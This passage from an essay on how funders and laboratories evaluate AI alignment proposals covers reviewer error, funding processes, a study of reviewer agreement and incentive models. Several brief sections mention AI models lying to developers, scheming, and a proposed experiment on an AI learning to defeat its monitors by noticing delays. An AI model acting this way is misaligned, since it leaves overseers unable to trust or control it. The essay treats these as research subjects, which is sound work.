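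If some proposers inflate more than others, the ranking also becomes less accurate. Suppose inflation averages half a point, varies between proposers with a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to quality. An evaluator who knows the average can subtract it, but the variation remains and acts as extra error. For the well-tested proposal above, s² rises from 0.25 to 1.25, the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the estimated quality for a score of 1.5 falls from 1.2 to about 0.7.

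Much of that harm falls on honest proposers, because the evaluator has to discount their scores too. In *A chain as strong as its strongest link* (2023), Gelman compares policy research to Gresham's law, in which bad money drives out good, because careful researchers find it hard to compete with those whose methods routinely produce overestimates. If the proposers with the weakest ideas inflate the most, this does more damage than random error would, because it hides the differences the evaluator is looking for.

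### Eight hundred proposals

Scores are useful for comparing proposals, but a laboratory also wants to know how likely a proposal is to work at all. Suppose a programme receives 800 proposals, of which 16 (2%) are sound and 784 are unsound. Each review passes 80% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones, which would be impressive for such difficult material.

The first review passes 12.8 sound proposals and 78.4 unsound ones on average. Only 14% of the proposals that pass are sound, even though the reviewers reject nine out of ten unsound ones, because so many were unsound to begin with. If a second review's mistakes are independent of the first's, it passes 10.2 of the sound proposals and 7.8 of the unsound ones, so 57% of the remaining proposals are sound. A third independent review raises this to 91%.

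These numbers are quicker to calculate using odds. The programme starts with 1 sound proposal for every 49 unsound ones. A sound proposal is eight times as likely as an unsound one to pass a review, so each independent review a proposal passes multiplies its odds of being sound by eight, from 1:49 to 8:49, then 64:49, then 512:49.

Three reviews also reject about half of the sound proposals, leaving 8 of the original 16. This loss is easier to justify when deciding whether to rely on a proposal than when deciding whether to fund it, because the rejected half might have become convincing with a year's work.

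The calculation depends heavily on the reviews being independent. If half of the first review's false acceptances, 39.2 proposals, have flaws that no reviewer of this kind can see, those proposals also pass every later review, while the other half fail at the usual rate.

| | Sound proposals left | Unsound left, independent reviews | Share sound | Unsound left, half with hidden flaws | Share sound |
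|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 784 | 2% | 784 | 2% |
| After one review | 12.8 | 78.4 | 14% | 78.4 | 14% |
| After two | 10.2 | 7.8 | 57% | 43.1 | 19% |
| After three | 8.2 | 0.8 | 91% | 39.6 | 17% |

The third review lowers the share of sound proposals among the survivors. By then almost all the unsound survivors have hidden flaws, so the review removes hardly any of them while still rejecting a fifth of the sound proposals. Arguably, a proposal with a hidden flaw should look just like a sound one, and so should also be wrongly rejected for bad reasons a fifth of the time. In that case the share of sound proposals rises to 22% and then 24%, but stays below 25% however many reviews the programme adds.

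In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar pattern in simulated firms. Half of their firms were highly skilled, and a firm's performance was its skill plus luck. In every period, the simulation replaced the worst-performing 10% with new firms. When each firm kept its initial luck for life, and extreme luck was fairly common, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards one half. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share kept rising, so surviving many periods was good evidence of skill only in that case.

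Adding reviewers to a panel has the same limitation. In Arbuzov's model, a panel of k reviewers whose biases have a correlation of r removes bias about as well as k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent reviewers would. For twelve reviewers and a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1. Averaging still removes most of their random disagreement, so the panel's verdict becomes much steadier while remaining almost as biased as one member's. (Arbuzov has not estimated these correlations from any real panel.)

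A different kind of check would help much more. Suppose the programme replaces the third review with a test that also passes 80% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, but catches hidden flaws as readily as other flaws. About 66% of the proposals that pass every check would then be sound, instead of 17%. Wentworth worries that evaluators miss whatever they don't know to look for, which would mean that no such test is available.

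### Nobody knows these numbers

One objection to all these calculations is that they need inputs nobody has. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions in Smith and Winkler's correction are supposed to come from. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* adds that the corrected values still rest on guesses about value and uncertainty, and may at worst hide old mistakes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that if the evaluator believes true values vary more than they do, the correction is too small and some of the overestimate remains.

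Evaluators can estimate the inputs to the shrinkage formula when they have a track record to use. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the formula to product experiments at Meta, using past experiments to estimate how much true effects vary. This version barely shrinks extremely large results, which makes sense if huge effects are more common than huge errors. Denrell and Liu's model supports the opposite treatment of extreme results, so even an evaluator with the right formula has to know which case applies. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction also depends on the decision-maker's objective.

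Alignment has no comparable record, because hardly any proposal has faced a test that revealed its true value. Funders could build a partial record by tracking how often outsiders who rerun the work reproduce its headline number. That would give them some idea of s for the parts of a proposal that anyone can check, but not for the inference from those parts to future systems.

Some of the conclusions hold without precise inputs. If the share of sound proposals were anywhere between 0.5% and 10%, a proposal that had passed one review of the quality assumed above would have a 4% to 47% chance of being sound, so it would still more likely be unsound. To be 90% confident in a proposal from a pool where 2% are sound, a laboratory needs evidence about 440 times as likely to come from a sound proposal as from an unsound one. A single review that passed 80% of sound proposals would have to pass fewer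 than one in 550 unsound ones. If nobody can justify claiming an error rate that low, one favourable review is not enough for 90% confidence.

In the same exercise, suppose that just one in twenty of the unsound proposals accepted by the first review had a flaw that the later reviews would also miss. Only 64% of the proposals that passed all three reviews would then be sound, instead of 91%. A programme may therefore learn more by finding out whether its reviewers share blind spots than by making each reviewer slightly more accurate.

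Ben-Haim's method for choosing without a prior is to set the lowest acceptable value, then pick the option whose score could be wrong by the largest multiple of its typical error before it fell below that value. If the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, the bold proposal above has a margin of (3 − 0.5)/2, or 1.25 typical errors, and the well-tested one has (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5, or 2, so the well-tested one wins. If the requirement rises above 1, the bold one wins, because the well-tested one's score of 1.5 then leaves too little room for error. The method still requires a rough estimate of how large the errors are.

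The simplest precaution is to choose the winner using one set of evidence, then measure it again with new evidence and believe only the new result. This requires neither a prior nor an error rate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the second estimate is right on average if it is unbiased and independent of the first. Averaging the two results would let some of the luck back in, and so would retesting five finalists and reporting the highest new score. Holding back evidence for the retest leaves less for making the choice. For a lie detector, the retest could use new lies, different models and a team that did not build it. This would remove the luck that helped the detector win, but any bias common to both tests would remain.

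## Screening applications and running expert review

Reviewers work from the written application, so a funder first has to decide what applicants must cover. For an alignment proposal, the most important topics are the failure it is meant to prevent or detect, the assumptions it depends on, the result that would count against it, and what it does not cover.

Take the lie detector again. Its proposers might answer that it is meant to catch a model that tells its developers something the model believes to be false. It depends on lying leaving a readable trace in the model's activations, and on that trace being the same whether someone told the model to lie or it picked up the habit in training. A balanced accuracy below 0.7 on models trained to lie would count against it. It does not cover models that have learned to evade it. A reviewer who has these answers knows where to look for trouble,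 which "catches 95% of lies" does not reveal. (Both of the probes that Cooney and colleagues compared would have failed that test.)

A funder should make these questions compulsory. Judging by Peng and colleagues' figures, more promotional applications tend to win, so an applicant who volunteers the limits of an idea is probably at a disadvantage. Requiring everyone to answer, and having reviewers score the answers, would reduce that disadvantage.

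Good answers don't prove that an applicant is careful, though, because an AI model can write them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) includes a proposal written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 for studying whether an AI system gets better at defeating its monitors by observing them from the inside, for example by noticing delays. The experiment would give one attacker a description of the monitoring, another the description and the records of earlier runs, and a third the true settings. According to the proposal, if even the true settings don't help, what the system can observe doesn't matter in that setting. This clearly states what would count against the worry, but such a statement becomes useful only later, when the funder can compare it with the results.

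### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The best-documented recent case is the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the fund grew to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back the fund. Some of the companies that may come to rely on this research are therefore helping to pay for it.

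UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the first-stage form. Applicants had up to 500 words for the problem, their solution and its novelty, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five earlier relevant works. UK AISI researchers called Research Sponsors then judged the eligible applications. The published schedule allowed about a week between the deadline and the results.

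Most of the selection happened at this short first stage. About one application in eight passed it, while six in ten shortlisted proposals won a grant. Of the roughly 740 rejected applicants, about 700 were turned down at this stage, each on the basis of some 1,200 words. Most of the false rejections probably happened here too, and they are hard to discover. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback. An applicant whose proposal a reviewer had misread therefore could not point this out. Unsuccessful applicants could revise and apply again in a later round. UK AISI announced one for the following summer, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

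Applications had to pass five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. None of them covers how the proposed method could fail. The closest is a mention of "potential risks and mitigation strategies" under feasibility, but it is part of a sentence on technical and logistical feasibility, so an applicant could satisfy it by planning for a late hire or a shortage of computing power. Such plans can help a project finish on time and within budget, but they don't address whether, for example, the lie detector it produces would fail on the next model.

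The other criteria call for originality beyond "incremental improvements", tangible outputs and a pathway to impact. These are reasonable, but each gives applicants a reason to describe the best case. A sixth criterion on how the method might fail would give reviewers something to weigh against those best-case claims. UK AISI's alignment team is well placed to write it, since the team already looks for gaps in research agendas.

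Between the two stages, each shortlisted applicant worked for three or four weeks with a Research Sponsor, who could advise on scope, methods, risks and budget and check the final text. This help can fix real flaws that would otherwise get a good idea rejected. It also improves the presentation of weak ideas, which makes them harder for the next reviewers to tell from good ones.

UK AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias". The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study became biased towards their side after fifteen minutes of preparation, so a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal is probably not a neutral judge of it. The separation was partial, because sponsors judged the first stage and stay in contact with the projects after the award. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications. UK AISI's *How to apply* says each funder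 in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field, because the people best able to judge a proposal will often be its author's colleagues, rivals or advisers. UK AISI lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the experts guiding the fund's direction, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, is one of the grantees. That doesn't show that he influenced the award, and UK AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts from the first quality review onwards.

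### Funders who go looking for proposals

Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also used open calls. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes its plan to spend about $40 million over five months, with initial applications of only 300 words. For a small grant, some further information and a short video call would usually be enough to reach a decision. Larger grants involved more discussion of the evaluators' main worries.

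The call came closer than the Alignment Project's criteria to requiring applicants to say which failure their proposal addresses. In it, the funder described two scenarios it was worried about and warned applicants that they might have to connect their work to those scenarios. Anyone proposing a new approach to aligning superintelligent systems also had to explain how it would deal with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.

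Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list was biased towards those its evaluators knew. Three of them faced a higher bar, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to superintelligence. Evaluators have little to check a proposal against in these areas, so a sceptical funder has some reason to discount high scores there. If evaluators fund the work they understand, the field may keep producing more of it.

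Since then the organisation has moved away from judging applications. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes staff who identify a gap in the field, search for someone to fill it and help that person start. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff had time for this. It expected to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI work in 2026.

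Recruiting this way reaches capable people who would never have applied, including those who doubt their ideas too much to spend a month on an application. But a grantmaker who designs a project and recruits its founder has become one of its proposers. Someone else should judge it, for the same reason that UK AISI kept its sponsors off the panel.

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* argues that Open Philanthropy relied too much on credentials and other visible signs of merit when judging proposals, and urges it to hire people who can judge conceptual research on its content. It also says that the Alignment Project's priorities mostly avoid the hard part of alignment, but that the fund may turn out to be one of the best. The reviewer discloses having helped several organisations raise a total of about $2 million, some of it from the funders under review.

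Muehlhauser, by contrast, credits the staff with more experience of AI safety grantmaking than anyone else, since they have made hundreds of grants since 2015 and have private information about how those grants turned out. A commenter on the post replied that the organisation's grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong. Another asked how much such funders use part-time outside reviewers, which is how a shortage of evaluators is usually handled elsewhere.

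A third commenter pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people for a month or two to investigate organisations and direct millions of dollars to them. The commenter asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving struggles to find enough grantmakers. Muehlhauser answered that good organisations can lack money because, for example, they are waiting for review or want a wider range of donors. He added that most of the new staff's time would go into strategy and creating projects, which take far longer than answering applications.

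Experience improves judgement only if evaluators find out when they were wrong. A grantmaker can learn within a year or two whether a team publishes what it promised. But the *Opinionated Review* points out that it may be too late to change the grant by the time it becomes clear whether the team's method holds up on a much more capable system. Someone who has made grants for ten years may therefore have learned to judge research teams well, but not alignment methods.

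### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues measured how much experienced people agree about such proposals. They started with 93 project proposals that researchers at Anthropic, UK AISI and the non-profit Redwood Research had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, the study had 135 proposals of a page or less, three for each of 45 questions.

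Ten paid AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals in sets of three. Four researchers reviewed each set, with about six minutes per proposal. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores.

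Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a better test than comparing partners, who may have talked each other into the same mistake. With two proposals to choose between, researchers who guessed would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
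| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only among the judgements that researchers still held strongly afterwards, not overall, and the 68% figure comes from just 58 comparisons. Perhaps discussion helped people learn which of their opinions deserved confidence. Averaging a researcher's first scores with the partner's did not raise agreement, which was 57% with averaging and 59% without. Three of the ten researchers never reported strong confidence after a discussion.

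Baig and colleagues also used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. A few minutes' conversation can often fix those problems. It is harder to resolve disagreements where researchers expect different facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases (23%), or differ on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count (21%). Stating the assumptions in an application won't settle the disagreements about facts, but it lets reviewers see which assumption they disagree about and whether an experiment could test it.

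Baig and colleagues built a benchmark for AI models from pairs of proposals. They kept a pair only if one researcher had judged it with strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. On the 92 remaining pairs, the other researchers' scores matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. Four proposals appeared ten times each, and agreement was about 70% when pairs containing them were excluded. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

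The rise from 53% to 77% came mostly from leaving out the harder comparisons. Those can be left out of a benchmark, but a funder has to decide on every application, even when reviewers are unsure. So 53% is closer to what a funder should expect from a quick first reading of similar proposals.

AI models did worse than the researchers on the 92 pairs. Nineteen models released between October 2025 and July 2026 scored from 41% to 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only one to beat chance by more than the margin of error, though only narrowly. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59%, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 58%, and the most powerful version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 48%.

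Some of the models' mistakes would matter to any funder using them for screening. Reversing the order of two proposals moved one model's estimate by an average of 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Showing the models examples of the researchers' judgements raised Kimi K3's accuracy to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models often used the examples to infer which techniques a researcher liked.

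In a small trial in December 2025, the same team picked two of 40 proposals written by a model and slipped them into a real selection round for the fellowship. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other ranked last, and none of the selectors noticed that they were AI-written. Baig and colleagues attribute the middling result partly to the models' ability and partly to the limits of quick human review. A funder who relies on quick review should expect many applications that take almost no effort to write and look about average.

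### Why agreement is not correctness

Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so the study can't show whether the experts preferred the ones that would have worked. Its benchmark measures how well a model predicts the experts' opinions. The experts came from only two organisations, the training programme MATS and the research centre Constellation, and may share assumptions that other alignment researchers reject. If all ten had liked the same popular method, their agreement would have been high even if the method could not work. Adding more experts with similar views would not have exposed the mistake, as with the hidden flaws in the earlier calculation.

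Low agreement is more informative because it limits how accurate the reviewers can be. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better. If two reviewers pick different proposals, exactly one of them is right, and if they pick the same one, they are both right or both wrong. Reviewers who agree on 53% of pairs can therefore have an average accuracy of at most 76.5%, which is 53% plus half of the other 47%. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 62% of the time.

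By the same reasoning, reviewers who agree 77% of the time are right at most 88.5% of the time on average. But they could be right as little as 11.5% of the time, if they are wrong whenever they agree. So high agreement doesn't prove that reviewers make few mistakes, although low agreement does prove that they make many.

### Grant panels and conferences elsewhere

Expert reviewers disagree in other fields as well as in alignment. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. The NIH eventually funded all 25, so the study shows that reviewers can't rank good applications consistently, but it doesn't test whether they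 can recognise bad ones.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. That is a high rate given how few papers get in, since two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers at random would disagree on only 35%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

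The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again, and that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. The Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its applicants, so chance probably played a large part there too.

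Reviewers' scores predict later results to some extent. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the investigator's record, so reviewers were not just rewarding famous names. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-examined the grants with scores in the top fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group, which is the kind of group most funders have to choose from.

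*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found a similar limit when it followed up on papers from the first NeurIPS experiment seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores did receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was better at identifying poor papers than good ones, which it identified badly.

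Citation counts are a weak measure of whether an alignment method works, because a flawed method can attract hundreds of citations, some from papers explaining the flaw. If review only partly predicts citations, which are easy to count, a funder shouldn't expect it to predict whether a method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

Novel ideas may face a further disadvantage. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 evaluators to 150 medical research proposals and hid the applicants' names. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. The second result might mean that experts see more flaws, but it also means that a proposal can score lower because the funder chose a specialist in its topic to review it.

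TASTE suggests the opposite about novelty. Baig and colleagues had AI models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel. The researchers comparing the proposals tended to prefer the one the models rated more novel, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. They had been instructed to penalise work that merely repeated published research, which may explain the difference. If so, a funder can change how reviewers treat novelty by changing their instructions.

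### Choices in running the review

These findings bear on several decisions a funder makes before review begins, including whether reviewers should know who wrote a proposal. Hiding names makes it harder to reward reputation, but it also hides useful evidence about whether the team can do the work and how it handled earlier results that went against it. The Alignment Project asked for career links at the first stage and made the team one of its criteria. As a compromise, reviewers can score the idea without names, record the score, and then see who is on the team. Reviewers in a small field will sometimes guess the author, but the recorded score at least lets the funder see how much the name changed their minds.

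Reviewers should also score proposals alone before they discuss them, because discussion can lead a panel to agree on scores that other panels would not give. In an earlier study, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues had four mock panels discuss the same health applications. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but drove the panels further apart. A funder who saw only one panel would have mistaken its growing agreement for progress. Baig and colleagues' design avoids this problem and needs only two pairs of reviewers who never speak to each other. A funder could do the same for a sample of its applications to find out how much its results depend on which reviewers it chose.

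The funder can average the reviewers' scores or keep them separate. An average of 3 may come from four reviewers who all thought a proposal passable, or from two who gave it 5 and two who gave it 1. The proposal with split scores is often the better choice for a research grant, where the funder can lose only the money. It is a much worse choice when the funder has to rely on the proposal working, because the two reviewers who gave it 1 may have seen a fatal flaw, and the funder then needs their reasons more than their scores.

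The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its recommenders spend their meetings on the cases where they disagree most. A staff member explains in the discussion below the *Opinionated Review* that each recommender draws a curve for every organisation, showing how much they think each additional dollar would be worth. Software uses the curves to identify the largest disagreements and to calculate how money would flow through each recommender to the organisations. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest at the start, and the others vote on whether to exclude a conflicted recommender from a decision.

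Finally, when reviewers can't tell proposals apart, a funder can draw lots. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this for its Explorer Grants, choosing at random among applications that meet its standard. Suppose the reviewers of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals had agreed on 30 to fund and 20 to reject. The fund could have chosen the other 30 it funded at random from the remaining 51. Reviewers would have saved the time they spent ranking proposals of similar quality, and an applicant in the middle group would have gained nothing from a more polished pitch. Because only chance would have separated the winners in that group from the losers, the fund could also have compared them a few years later to learn what its grants had achieved.

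A lottery may attract hasty applications from people who hope to qualify for the draw, and it keeps a single knowledgeable reviewer from arguing for an unusual idea. It is also suitable only for funding decisions. If reviewers can't tell which of several methods would keep a powerful system safe, a laboratory has no grounds for relying on any of them.

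## Rewarding proposers and reviewers for accuracy

A funder can try to make overstatement less profitable, as well as trying to spot it. Economists have long studied how to learn from experts who have a stake in the decision, and their models show when such an expert's claims are informative. Most of these models concern salesmen, lobbyists and job applicants, so a funder has to check that the assumptions fit alignment proposals before applying the conclusions.

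### Advice that nobody can check

The hardest case is an expert whose claims nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something the decider doesn't and can send any message without penalty. In the standard example, the expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, the expert is a proposer, the decider is a funder, and the number is the proposal's quality. The funder wants to give support that matches the quality, while the proposer wants support that exceeds it by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the support given and the support it wanted.

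A biased proposer would not report a proposal's true quality even if the funder believed every report. With a bias of 0.05 and a proposal of quality 0.60, the proposer would report 0.65. If the funder expected this and subtracted 0.05, the proposer would add 0.10 instead, and soon the funder could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

Rough grades can still be believable, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows. Suppose the proposer can only call the proposal "weak" or "strong", with the boundary at quality t. A funder who hears "weak" gives t/2, the average quality of weak proposals, and one who hears "strong" gives (t + 1)/2. The grades are believable only if a proposer exactly at the boundary is indifferent between the two words, so the support that proposer wants, t + b, must lie halfway between the two amounts. That gives t = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.4 for a bias b of 0.05. A proposer with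 quality 0.39 then wants support of 0.44, which is slightly closer to the 0.20 that "weak" brings than to the 0.70 that "strong" brings, so the proposer admits that the proposal is weak.

With more grades, each has to be 4b wider than the one below it. N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, which is equivalent to a condition Dean (2017) derives in *Cheap Talk*. A bias of 0.01 allows seven grades. A bias of 0.05 allows three, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or above, the funder learns nothing from what the proposer says. Even when the bias is small, the top grade is the widest. With a bias of 0.05, the top of the three grades covers more than half the range, so a funder can't tell from the proposer's claims whether a proposal is excellent or only fairly good.

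*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) finds that a little random error can improve communication. With a bias of 0.1, replacing one message in 126 with a random one makes three grades possible instead of two. Because the funder has to allow for mistakes, it responds to a low report more favourably, which is closer to what the proposer wanted. But the funder's average loss falls by only about 3%, which is too little to justify adding errors to applications.

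Unlike the proposer in this example, many real proposers want unlimited support. The MIT lecture compares them to job applicants, who all say yes when asked whether they are good workers. Alignment researchers usually care whether powerful systems are safe, so their bias may be small when a laboratory asks whether it can rely on their method, but it is probably larger when a funder asks whether to pay them to work on it for another two years.

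### Evidence that proposers can hide but not fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates this kind of cheap talk from models in which experts can withhold information but can't lie about it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a model of the second kind, in which a salesman can show or conceal each fact about a product. He found that a sensible buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman conceals, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters.

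Suppose, for example, that every team has tested its lie detector on models trained to lie, and that scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. If the funder assumes that any unpublished score is average, at 0.7, every team above 0.7 will publish. The remaining scores now average 0.6, so teams above 0.6 publish too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.55. This continues until only the team with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

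Milgrom points out that the argument works only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A funder usually can't. A team that gives no score for trained lies may have had a bad result or may never have run the test. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, in which case the salesman shows the best ones. An application of about 1,200 words has room for perhaps three test results. If a detector's accuracy varies between models as much as the older probe's did in Cooney and colleagues' study, its team can fill that space with its three best results. A funder who knew that the team had tried 31 models would discount those results, but the team needn't mention the other 28.

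A funder can make unreported results easier to interpret. Its call for proposals can list the tests and models that every applicant must report on, with "not run" as a permitted answer. For work already under way, it can ask teams to register each major experiment before running it, so that the funder can tell when a result is missing.

Without such a rule, silence is an unreliable sign of bad results. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) reports that in one study, top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely. In another, the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while others with relatively high ratings did so to stand out from lower-rated ones. A famous laboratory might similarly feel no need to publish a good result, and a funder who assumed the result was bad would be wrong.

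Punishing concealment can backfire too. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, made the seller disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Grant applicants don't normally compensate anybody, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that heavier penalties produce more openness.

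### Whom to check when checking is expensive

A funder who can't take claims on trust can check them, but checking takes resources. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) worked out the best rule for giving one prize to one of several claimants when the decider can investigate claims but can't use payments to influence the claimants. One of their examples is a funding agency with a grant to award.

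In this example, three proposers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each know how much their own proposal is worth to the funder. That value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Checking a proposal costs 0.08 and reveals its true value.

1. The funder names a favourite, say Ana, before anyone makes a claim.
2. All three state what their proposals are worth. If neither Ben nor Carla claims more than 0.40, Ana gets the grant and the funder checks nobody.
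3. If Ben or Carla claims more than 0.40, the funder checks whichever of the three claims is highest, including Ana's.
4. If the check confirms the claim, that proposer gets the grant. If it doesn't, the grant goes to someone else.

The check breaks even when the best rival proposal is worth 0.40. Accepting Ana's proposal unchecked brings the funder 0.50 on average. Checking it first and then choosing the better of the two proposals brings 0.58 on average, or 0.50 after paying for the check.

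Nobody gains by lying under this rule. If Ben's proposal is worth 0.30, he loses whether he claims 0.30 or 0.90, because the higher claim triggers a check that he fails. Ana's claim matters only when a rival has claimed more than 0.40, and then she can win only by passing a check herself.

In this example the rule gives the funder about 0.68 on average after costs. Always checking the highest claim would give 0.67 and choosing at random would give 0.50, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the threat of a check rather than from having a favourite. Having a favourite matters more when checks cost more. If a check cost 0.20, the cutoff would rise to 0.63 and the funder would skip the check 40% of the time. If it cost 0.50, the funder would never check.

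Other things being equal, the best favourite is the proposer whose claims are hardest to check. That makes sense for a grant, where the worst outcome is a wasted award. But a laboratory that used this rule to choose a method to rely on would accept the least checkable method without checking it. The rule also assumes that a check reveals the whole truth, and no check of an alignment proposal can do that before the system it is meant to align exists.

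A funder can also check claims after making the award. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied the case where the winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many applicants, the best rule is to shortlist everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then pick the winner from the shortlist at random. Applicants gain nothing by claiming to be superb rather than good enough, and those with weak proposals have less reason to lie because they have some chance anyway. This is a reason to use a lottery even when reviewers could rank the shortlist.

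Checks of alignment work are often expensive and noisy. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, designed rules that get people to report their own performance honestly with little checking. They found this much harder when the checks make mistakes, so they turned to scoring rules, which reward a forecast by how close it is to the outcome.

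### Paying for both sides of the case

Someone has to look for a flaw before anyone can check it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be better to pay two people to argue opposite sides than to pay one neutral person to investigate both.

Suppose a laboratory can adopt a method, abandon it or make no change. It can't see how hard an investigator works, so it can only pay according to the decision that follows. If it pays a single investigator for evidence that leads to a change, an investigator who has found a good argument for the method has a reason to stop, because a good argument against it would cancel the first and lose the payment. If the laboratory instead pays when it makes no change, the investigator can earn the money by finding nothing. If it hires two advocates and pays one for adoption and the other for abandonment, each has a reason to keep searching.

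An alignment proposal's proposer already argues for it, but the case against it usually depends on unpaid reviewers with a few minutes or hours to spare. Paying people to build that case, either as assigned critics or through the contests in which critics attack a shortlist, would correct the imbalance. The critic should not also be the judge, because people who argue for one side tend to start believing in it.

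Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) note in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to paying according to the outcome. Their own paper studies experts without such a contract, and they warn that untrained intuition is a poor guide to how an opponent affects an expert's incentive to gather evidence. A laboratory that pays a critic the same fee whatever the critic finds shouldn't expect the benefits of Dewatripont and Tirole's model. But a critic paid only for a rejection has a reason to exaggerate flaws and hide reassuring results, so the laboratory still has to check both sides' evidence.

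### Putting a price on a forecast

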